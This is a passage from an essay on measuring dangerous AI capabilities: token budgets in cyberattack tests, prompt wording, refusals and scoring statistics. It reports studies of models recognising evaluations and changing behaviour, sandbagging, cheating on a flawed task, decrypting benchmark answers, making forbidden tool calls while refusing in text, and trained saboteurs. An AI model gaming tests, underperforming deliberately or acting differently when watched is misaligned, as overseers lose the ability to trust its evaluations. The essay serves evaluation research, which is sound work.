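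The three prompts ask for different conduct, so a well-behaved model should respond to them differently. Each score describes the model's propensity in one situation, and the large differences between the scores don't mean that the test is faulty.

Including tools also exposed behaviour that a text-only test would have missed. When urged to use its tools, GPT-5.2 refused in its written reply in 266 conversations, but in 211 of those it also made a forbidden tool call.

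### More computing in cyberattack tests

The evidence on computing budgets bears more directly on dangerous capabilities. Testers usually limit the total number of tokens a model may read and write during a task. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. The attack on the company network required 32 steps, and the attack on the industrial control system required seven.

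Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This appears to be a relative gain, which would raise an average of 9.8 steps on the company network to about 15.6. The larger budget required no extra technical skill from the person running the attack. Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from 2024 averaged 1.7 steps on the company network and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8.

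The best run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models have since finished the whole attack, but none with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have missed this capability.

AISI and the security company Irregular found a similar pattern on shorter hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from large budgets than older ones did. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford them.

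A model that runs out of tokens might still have failed with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed. Doubling the limit barely helped, and the government testers suspected the model was using its tokens unproductively. Evaluators can only find out whether more tokens would help by running the test with a larger budget.

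In the rewritten hacking challenges of Honarvar and colleagues, nearly all the failures occurred when models reached the limit of 200,000 tokens. The models might have solved many more challenges with a larger budget, more typical of AISI's tests.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared the tokens a task requires with the time a skilled person would need. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and took the cheapest successful run for each. The results roughly follow a power law:

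tokens needed ≈ *k* × (human time)^*β*, with *β* between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here *k* is a constant. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. AISI also gives a looser guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. Those figures rise faster than they would under the formula, so they are only rough orders of magnitude. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

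Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The budget therefore affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a given chance of completing. On AISI's hacking tasks, the leading models' horizon for an 80% chance of success was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

The models must also have been failing on many longer tasks for reasons other than the budget. With 20 times as many tokens, the horizon grew only sevenfold. If the budget had been the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold.

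The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the year before the post, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

### Where extra computing helps less

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended AISI's work to benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, none of which tests a dangerous capability. The researchers tested six models. They raised the token limits, let the models summarise earlier work when they ran short of space, and allowed them to submit up to 999 answers.

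The table shows the average gain over the budgets that published tests typically use, or over the upper end where those budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
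| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains for the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's July post reports a much larger gain on the same two benchmarks, about 25%, when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. FrontierMath's gain is uncertain because it was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench scores hardly improved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

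Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from information that most users would not have. In half the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. Scores rose 15.5 points in those runs and 8.3 in the others. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, so this feedback is realistic in a hacking test. Someone at a keyboard has no comparable way to check whether a laboratory protocol is right. AISI's curves don't cover hazardous biology, and the results for cyberattacks may not carry over to it.

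Several short attempts can also achieve more than one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same computing budget into ten attempts and counting a success if any worked raised the score from 42% to 61%. The gain was only 3 points on FrontierMath, and newer models generally benefited less. Extra computing may therefore allow more tries rather than improve reasoning. *Humans don't just sample*, a blog post from June 2026, compared AI agents with people in a two-week coding contest. The agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best people kept improving until the end. For a claim about misuse, it often matters little whether success comes from persistence or strategy, because an attacker can retry too, but it does matter if a failed first attempt would alert the target.

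### Artefacts and capability curves

Missing answer options and a small computing budget can both lower a score, but testers should treat them differently. Without the options, the model is answering a different question, so the lower score is an artefact of the test. The tester should repair the scaffold and discard that score, because averaging it with the correct one would keep some of the error in the result. Gringras notes that a company using this exact scaffold for multiple-choice questions would see the same loss in practice. The score therefore describes that product, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

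A larger budget leaves the task and the standard of success unchanged. A model that breaks into a network after 40 million tokens has really broken into it. Its failure at 10 million is also a valid result, since it describes what someone with less money could achieve. The tester should therefore keep both results and report success as a curve. McFadyen and colleagues define it as:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ × [*κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*]

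*N* is the number of runs, *s*ᵢ is the score that run *i* eventually earned, and *κ*ᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that score. The square bracket equals 1 if the run earned that score within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 percentage points. A developer with a 20% threshold would clear the model if it tested at 2 million tokens, but the model would reach the threshold at about 14 million. The developer can then ask whether a plausible attacker could afford that much computing. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, each success would cost about $33.

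Larger budgets can introduce artefacts. A model that can keep submitting answers to a four-option question will eventually hit the right one, which raises *g*, the chance of earning credit without the skill. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Their curve also can't fall, because it keeps the best answer so far even if the model later submits a worse one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench.

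The slope at the end of the curve shows whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as nearly flat if its final slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. A better scaffold might raise even a flat curve, so flatness doesn't prove that a model has reached its ceiling.

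Published results often lack the information to draw such a curve. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit. Testers also count tokens differently. A model rereads much of the same text at every step, and some testers leave out these repeats. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens per task, counting repeats. On a logarithmic scale, the choice of count moves the curve sideways without changing its shape, so readers comparing two testers' curves need to know which count each used.

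## How can a refusal or a recognised test look like a missing capability?

More tokens and a better scaffold raise a score only if the model is trying to do the task. It may instead refuse, recognise the test and change its behaviour, or underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Rewording the prompt can trigger any of these responses without making the task harder.

Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks if it attempted them all. It would score 30 if it refused half of them, deliberately failed half, or mistook half for tests of restraint and stopped before running the exploit. As with the spinach question, a weaker model that always tries could get the same score.

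The transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, offers more to go on than the score.

| Cause of the low score | What the transcript may contain | How it can pass for inability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | Real attempts, errors and dead ends | (it is inability) |
| Refusal | An open refusal, or a vague or partial answer | The scorer counts it as a wrong answer |
| Reaction to a recognised test | Remarks that the scenario looks artificial, guesses about its purpose | The model acts on its guess without mentioning it |
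| Sandbagging | Reasoning about why a low score would be useful, mistakes on steps the model handles elsewhere | The reasoning is absent and the mistakes are plausible |

Blind guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions earns 25% on average. If a model scores far below that, either the scorer counted refusals as errors or the model knew enough to avoid the right answers. A score near 25% doesn't rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because a model that sandbagged carefully would keep its score near that level.

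### What transcripts miss

*Sandbagging*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check in which Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts from another model. It rated each from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. A grader like this should catch open refusals, but it will be less reliable at spotting a deliberately wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake, especially if the grader is weak in the subject.

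A transcript with no mention of testing is weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three replies to each. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, although the models' internal activations distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. The judge was told to choose the lower rating when in doubt, so it may have missed some hints.

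Refusals and remarks about testing can also be hard to separate. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of the same system card, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being evaluated than Claude Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

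When a model very often says it is being tested, testers may give up on getting a result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess an advanced model's alignment for this reason.

### Helpful-only models

Developers handle refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. In the Mythos Preview check, 597 of the 1,000 transcripts came from a helpful-only version. Anthropic used this version for the biology tests, where refusals are more likely to lower the score.

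The same method makes comparisons between models fairer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version with reduced safety training was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. In a comparison of the released versions, part of any difference might have come from how often each model refused. In Anthropic's tests of AI agents, for example, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model.

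Removing refusals from the model does not remove safeguards outside it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added to Fable. When they block a request, an older model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology) answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone running a virology test on Fable could therefore be scoring Opus 5 on many of the questions, with no refusals in the transcript to explain the result. Anthropic turned the safeguards off when it measured how many known software vulnerabilities Opus 5.5 could rediscover.

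A helpful-only model can still recognise a test and sandbag. Its training also differs from that of the released model, which could leave one of them slightly better at the task, so a low score for the helpful-only version doesn't strictly prove that the released version is weak. Testing the helpful-only version also doesn't measure how often the released version would refuse, which matters for a claim about typical users. Some testers also fine-tune a model to counter underperformance, which is a different technique from leaving out refusals.

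### How well models recognise a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. None of their experiments measured a dangerous capability. In the first experiment, each model read 500 chat transcripts and judged whether each one came from a test or from real use.

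The researchers scored this with the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3 14B, reached 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 in an earlier study.

Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Size mattered less, adding about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and letting a model reason first made no reliable difference. These models are much smaller than the ones whose dangerous capabilities worry developers, so the scores are weak evidence of what Mythos or Astra would detect.

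Much of the skill at telling tests from real requests was recognising what a benchmark looks like. Another dataset varied format and purpose separately, so some real requests were laid out like benchmark questions and some tests read like casual chat. On that dataset, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions about whether the model was currently under its developers' oversight, even the mildest rewording significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. So rewording a prompt without changing the task can also change whether a model classifies the prompt as a test.

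### Hypothetical, real and graded requests

Recognising a test only matters for the score if the model then acts differently. Nayan and colleagues measure this with what they call the safety validity gap:

SVG(*S*, *c*₁, *c*₂) = |*S*(*c*₁) − *S*(*c*₂)|

*S* is a measure of safe behaviour, such as the share of requests a model refuses. The contexts *c*₁ and *c*₂ contain the same task but differ in how much they resemble a test. If a model refuses 20% of requests in one context and 12% in the other, the gap is 8 percentage points. The absolute value does not show the direction of the change, so the researchers also report the signed difference.

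In their best-known result, refusals fell by 5.8 points when a request was presented as hypothetical instead of real. This result comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, tested on 2,587 pairs of prompts.

| Type of reply | Presented as real | Presented as hypothetical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Soft refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% |

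The lost refusals became ambiguous replies, and compliance hardly changed. For the same replies, the validity gap is therefore 5.8 points when measured by refusals and close to zero when measured by compliance. The result is hard to interpret because nearly three quarters of the replies were ambiguous in both conditions. On a capability test, the hypothetical version might not have raised the model's score, because an ambiguous answer usually scores no better than a refusal.

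A broader experiment tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. It compared the original wording with four other framings for each model, giving 140 comparisons. When a judge model scored the responses, 21 comparisons showed a significant change after correcting for multiple comparisons. When a simple search for refusal phrases was used instead, only one did. The choice of scorer therefore mattered as much here as it did on ordinary benchmarks.

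The largest increase in compliance was 30.1 points, for Qwen2 7B under hypothetical framing. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) suggest in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that such increases may occur because a model that detects a test complies more readily if it sees no real consequences.

But test recognition alone doesn't explain two of the averages. Mean compliance was 18.0% with the original wording. It fell to 12.2% when the prompt presented the situation as real, and to 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response. If the models had been reacting to whether they were in a test, these two framings should have moved compliance in opposite directions. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes a model more careful.

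Nayan and colleagues also ran 120 harmless prompts as a control. The average gap was 0.14 percentage points and the largest was 0.83, which is one reply in 120. The two sets of prompts had identical text, so these small gaps show that the test software added almost no noise. The control prompts had no hypothetical or graded framing, so the result doesn't show whether such framing would change answers to harmless questions.

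Among the small open models studied, those better at recognising tests tended to be less swayed by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for model size, and among the instruction-tuned models alone.

### What the model thinks the test is for

OpenAI's researchers found something similar in much stronger coding agents. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) gave six models a propensity test of whether agents respect warnings. They compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

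Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the difference. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads). In those cases, they presumably took the genuine warning for a planted one and ignored it.

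Those two figures show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised their success substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap between test and real use is less certain than the result of the experiment.

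In *How we measure alignment*, a statement from around the start of December 2026, OpenAI accepts that evaluation awareness can make it overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. It adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

Google DeepMind researchers similarly found that recognising an artificial scenario did not reliably improve Gemini's behaviour, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest.

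In a capability test, the tester may want the model to treat a hacking task as a contest, because it then has good reason to do its best. If the model thinks the task is checking whether it will attack computers when asked, it should decline, and its score will be low. The wording of the task can lead the model to either interpretation.

A model that recognises a test can even score higher than its skill warrants. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of an ordinary benchmark for finding obscure facts on the web in which the model identified the test and decrypted the answers. OpenAI's models tried to obtain the solutions to ExploitGym, an evaluation of dangerous cybersecurity skills, though Kumari notes that OpenAI did not conclude that the models had recognised the test.

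### How much awareness changes results

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among its limitations, it lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

According to Kumari, the report gives two broad reasons why a model might sandbag. It might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which presumably matters when the task calls for deception, or it might have a misaligned aim, such as improving its chances of release or reducing the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct a model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic discusses these as possibilities, not as cases it found.

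Anthropic responds by building more realistic tests, some based on real internal transcripts, and by relying partly on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use. Monitoring is good evidence about propensity, but it is much less useful for dangerous capabilities, because the developer needs to know about them before release.

The report covers events up to 15 July, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so it predates Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The company said Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real settings is harder to predict because the model often suspects it is being evaluated.

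cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the method behind these numbers. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs of awareness inside the model, and a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the internal signs connect awareness to a concrete choice or action. The 43% therefore leaves out transcripts in which the model suspected a test but did nothing about it. Nor is it a rate of sandbagging, since the choice in question might be to act more carefully. The audit looks at behaviour and doesn't measure dangerous capabilities.

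cheema's main objection is that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A little algebra shows why both are needed. If *r* is the share of runs in which awareness affects the model, then:

observed score − score without awareness = *r* × (score when affected − score without awareness)

With *r* at 0.43, a 20-point effect in the affected runs moves the overall score by 8.6 points. Awareness could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and readers can't tell which from *r* alone.

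To find out whether noticing a test changes a model's behaviour, the tester has to vary the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing runs in which the model noticed the test with runs in which it didn't would not be enough, because models probably notice tests more often in the strangest scenarios, and those may produce odd behaviour anyway.

Anthropic has experimented with suppressing models' internal signs of awareness that they are being tested, and describes this work in its system cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the suppression made Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse. Awareness of being tested had therefore made that model's behaviour look safer than it otherwise would.

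Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found an effect in the same direction a year earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. The agents in Hsu and Arnesen's study erred in the opposite direction, so a correction developed on one test could make the result of another less accurate.

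*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which appeared in November, is an outside attempt to measure the effect in the newest models. It used a task that tempts the model to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

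The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a stronger cue than most tests contain. Still, a developer who had seen only the 7% would have concluded that Fable 5.2 almost never cheats. The model cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flaw in its scoring, even though no temptation had been planted.

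## Does catching hidden capability make a test less robust?

A tester who suspects that a low score hides a capability can try more wordings of the prompt. Each new wording is another chance to detect the capability, but also another chance for a model without it to pass by luck. More wordings can therefore raise both the test's detection sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Detection sensitivity is the probability that the test flags a model that has the capability, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a model that lacks it. Judging a test requires both numbers, because a test that flags every model has perfect sensitivity and one that flags none has no false alarms.

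### Four ways to combine the results

After testing a model on the same tasks under several wordings, the tester has to turn the scores into one verdict. The usual choices are the score under one wording fixed in advance, the mean, an upper quantile (such as the score that only the top tenth of wordings reach) and the maximum.

A fixed prompt works well for comparing models because it takes few resources and treats every model identically, even if it suits one of them better. For testing what each model can do, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testing bodies, allows the prompts to differ. Published prompts are not always neutral. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most reported scores were above the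 median for plausible prompts. A developer can cause this unintentionally by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

The mean score across wordings supports claims about typical use, provided that the wordings resemble what people write. The number of wordings needed for a stable average depends on how much of the variation comes from the prompt. The mean can be far below the maximum. In a rhyming task that Mizrahi and colleagues used in 2024, two small models tied for first place at 74% with their best instructions, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all the paraphrases.

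The maximum score across prompts suits claims about what a model can do at all, including claims that it lacks a capability. However, the maximum keeps rising as the tester tries more wordings. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows this for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model that is now very old. The model's best score averaged 29 with one paraphrase, 42 with three and 54 with ten, while its worst fell from 29 to 10. The best scores come from choosing the best paraphrase separately for each question in hindsight, which a user who didn't already know the right answer could not do.

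An upper quantile is a fixed target, so testing more wordings makes the estimate more precise instead of pushing it up. It also suits claims about risk at a particular scale of use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The 99th percentile of these probabilities is roughly the highest to expect among 100 prompts, and the 99.99th percentile is roughly the highest among 10,000.

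Few testers can run 10,000 prompts many times each, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from smaller tests. They transform each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. To check the method, they had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

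The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Jones and colleagues single out underestimates as a safety risk because they give developers false confidence. Their tests measured whether Claude models from 2024 would produce harmful information, which depends on willingness as well as capability.

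### How luck adds up over wordings

Suppose a test gives a model 20 tries under each wording and flags it if any wording yields at least 4 successes. A weak model succeeds 5% of the time by luck, whatever the wording. With one wording, it has a 1.6% chance of reaching 4 successes. If the chance of a false alarm under one wording is *f* and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over *N* wordings is:

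1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The test flags the weak model about 15% of the time with ten wordings and about 55% with fifty. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives a more extreme example, a program that scans documents for malicious instructions. It splits a 2,000-word document into 402 windows and flags the document if any window looks suspicious, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 98% per document.

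Now suppose a capable model succeeds 60% of the time under one of ten wordings and 5% of the time under the rest. A test that uses one randomly chosen wording flags the model only about 11% of the time, while a test that uses all ten wordings flags it almost always. The model's mean success rate is only 10.5%, so it barely reflects the capability. If the tester flagged only models whose mean reached 20%, the same rate as 4 out of 20, this model would almost certainly pass as safe.

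The tester could keep all ten wordings and demand more successes. That works well here because 60% is far above 5%, but less well for a model that reaches only 25% under its best wording. The table shows the chance that each of several rules flags the model.

| Rule | Runs | Weak model (5% under every wording) | Capable model (60% under one wording in ten) | Less capable model (25% under one wording in ten) |
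| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random wording gets 4 of 20 | 20 | 1.6% | 11% | 9% |
| Any of ten wordings gets 4 of 20 | 200 | 15% | about 100% | 81% |
| Any of ten wordings gets 6 of 20 | 200 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 38% |
| At least two of ten wordings get 4 of 20 | 200 | 1.0% | 13% | 11% |
| All ten wordings together get 17 of 200 | 200 | 2.4% | 89% | 23% |
| Any of ten gets 4 of 20, and the best wording then gets 4 of 20 on fresh items | 200 or 220 | 0.2% | about 100% | 59% |
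| Any of ten gets 4 of 20, and the best wording then gets 12 of 100 on fresh items | 200 or 300 | under 0.1% | about 100% | 76% |

When the number of runs is fixed, reducing false alarms means missing more hidden capability. With 200 runs, raising the threshold from 4 successes to 6 nearly eliminates false alarms but cuts the chance of catching the less capable model from 81% to 38%. Requiring success under two wordings is a crude upper quantile, and it misses almost any capability that appears under only one wording in ten.

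Adding up all the successes works surprisingly well for the 60% model, but only because the threshold is 8.5% and the tester knows that chance alone produces a 5% success rate. The total also can't distinguish a model that reaches 60% under one wording from a model that succeeds 10.5% of the time under every wording. An attacker who found the right wording would find the first model far more useful.

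### Why fresh items help

Retesting the best wording on 20 new items cuts the false-alarm rate from 15% to about 0.2%, because a wording that did well by chance would have to do so again. The capable model passes the retest almost every time. The retest catches the less capable model 59% of the time, compared with 38% for the stricter bar of 6 successes, with a similar false-alarm rate. It adds little work, since the tester needs the 20 new runs only when the first round flags a model. A retest of 100 items catches the less capable model 76% of the time and raises even fewer false alarms.

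Testing more wordings can also help if the rule for flagging a model changes too. With fifty wordings and 20 runs of each, or 1,000 runs in total, the tester could flag a model only if at least three wordings each produce 4 or more successes. The false-alarm rate would be about 4.5% instead of 55%, and the test would still almost always flag a model that succeeds 60% of the time under five of the fifty wordings.

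The retest also protects against a wrong guess about how often the weak model succeeds by luck. If that rate were 8% instead of 5%, the test with ten wordings would flag the model in about 52% of cases. Adding a retest on 20 fresh items would reduce this to under 4%.

These figures assume that chance successes are independent from run to run. If the model has seen one of the tasks in training, it may solve that task under every wording, so false alarms won't accumulate at the predicted rate. Fresh items expose that problem too, because the model is unlikely to have memorised them. They don't correct for a judge that is too lenient, since it will be just as lenient on the retest. The winning wording must also leave the task unchanged, because a prompt that gives away part of the solution could pass any number of retests.

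Luck matters more when *g*, the chance of earning credit without the skill, is high. It is a serious problem for multiple-choice tests and for tests with an unreliable judge. But if a task requires a working exploit and a model succeeds by luck only once in a thousand tries, a tester could try fifty wordings and the chance that any of them gets 4 lucky successes in 20 tries would still be less than one in a million. Testers of hacking skill can therefore try many prompts with little risk of a false alarm, as long as the scoring is sound and the model hasn't cheated or seen the answers.

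### The winner's curse on real benchmarks

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. The option with the highest observed score usually scored that high partly because of luck. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes the problem to using the same data to choose the prompt and to report its performance. A developer can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another.

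Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect in automated prompt searches for eleven open-weight models. They used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so the results concern ordinary benchmarks. On the items used to choose it, the winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method.

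Luck explains only part of that gap. The reference gives almost equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so a truly better prompt will also score above it. Another method they tried gives a fairer comparison. It picked the winner on half the items, scored it on the other half, and repeated this ten times. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the ordinary winning scores, so luck probably inflated those scores by less than a point on these tests.

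The overestimate can be larger when many candidates compete. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied rankings of models instead of prompts, but picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the top score in both cases. The paper estimated that the top score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high across 14 ordinary benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries, correction lowered the two leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%.

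Xu and colleagues' correction repeatedly draws a random sample of the tasks (about 270 of the 500 for SWE-bench Verified), ranks the models on that sample and records how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales the average excess down to match the size of the full test. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

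The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Dangerous-capability tests are often short. All else equal, the 0.9-point overstatement on 500 tasks would grow to about 4.5 points on 20. Short tests also make it harder to hold back fresh items, especially in biology, where experts have to write them. A correction like Xu and colleagues' needs no new items, but it estimates the average effect of luck, not whether this particular winner was lucky.

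### When a stable score hides the capability

A tester may try to avoid false alarms by building a measure that changes little with the wording. This can go wrong in the opposite direction. Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score that rewards both a high maximum and consistency:

combined score = maximum × [1 − (maximum − mean)]

The combined score is meant for people choosing a model for a product such as a general chatbot, where users write their own prompts. These people have good reason to penalise a model that works only when the user finds the right phrase. In a test for a dangerous capability, the penalty would be a mistake. The capable model in the worked example has a maximum of 0.60 and a mean of 0.105, so its combined score is 0.30. A model that succeeds 35% of the time under every wording scores 0.35 and looks more capable, although it could never reach 60%.

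Counting only the tasks that a model solves under every wording would be even worse. The result would be very stable, but it would discard the successes that depend on wording, which an attacker could exploit. A test is robust if its verdict stays the same under changes that should not matter to the claim being tested. If the claim is that nobody can get the model to use a skill, then a wording that unlocks the skill matters, and a measure that ignores it is insensitive rather than robust.

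Anthropic encountered a similar problem in a test of propensity, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The company trained three models to sabotage its work openly and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to find the saboteurs.

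Only one of them stood out in the average scores. The other two looked much like the harmless models, which also behaved erratically at times. The researcher found those two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, where both had committed sabotage and said they intended to.

One of the harmless models had also given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The researcher looked for more examples of clear sabotage but could not confirm any, and put the probability that either harmless model was a saboteur below 50%. Starting with the most extreme transcripts and then looking for further evidence is much like retesting on fresh items. All five identifications were correct, but five models are too few to estimate either error rate reliably. Models that sabotaged subtly would have been much harder to catch.

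### A formal model of missed capabilities

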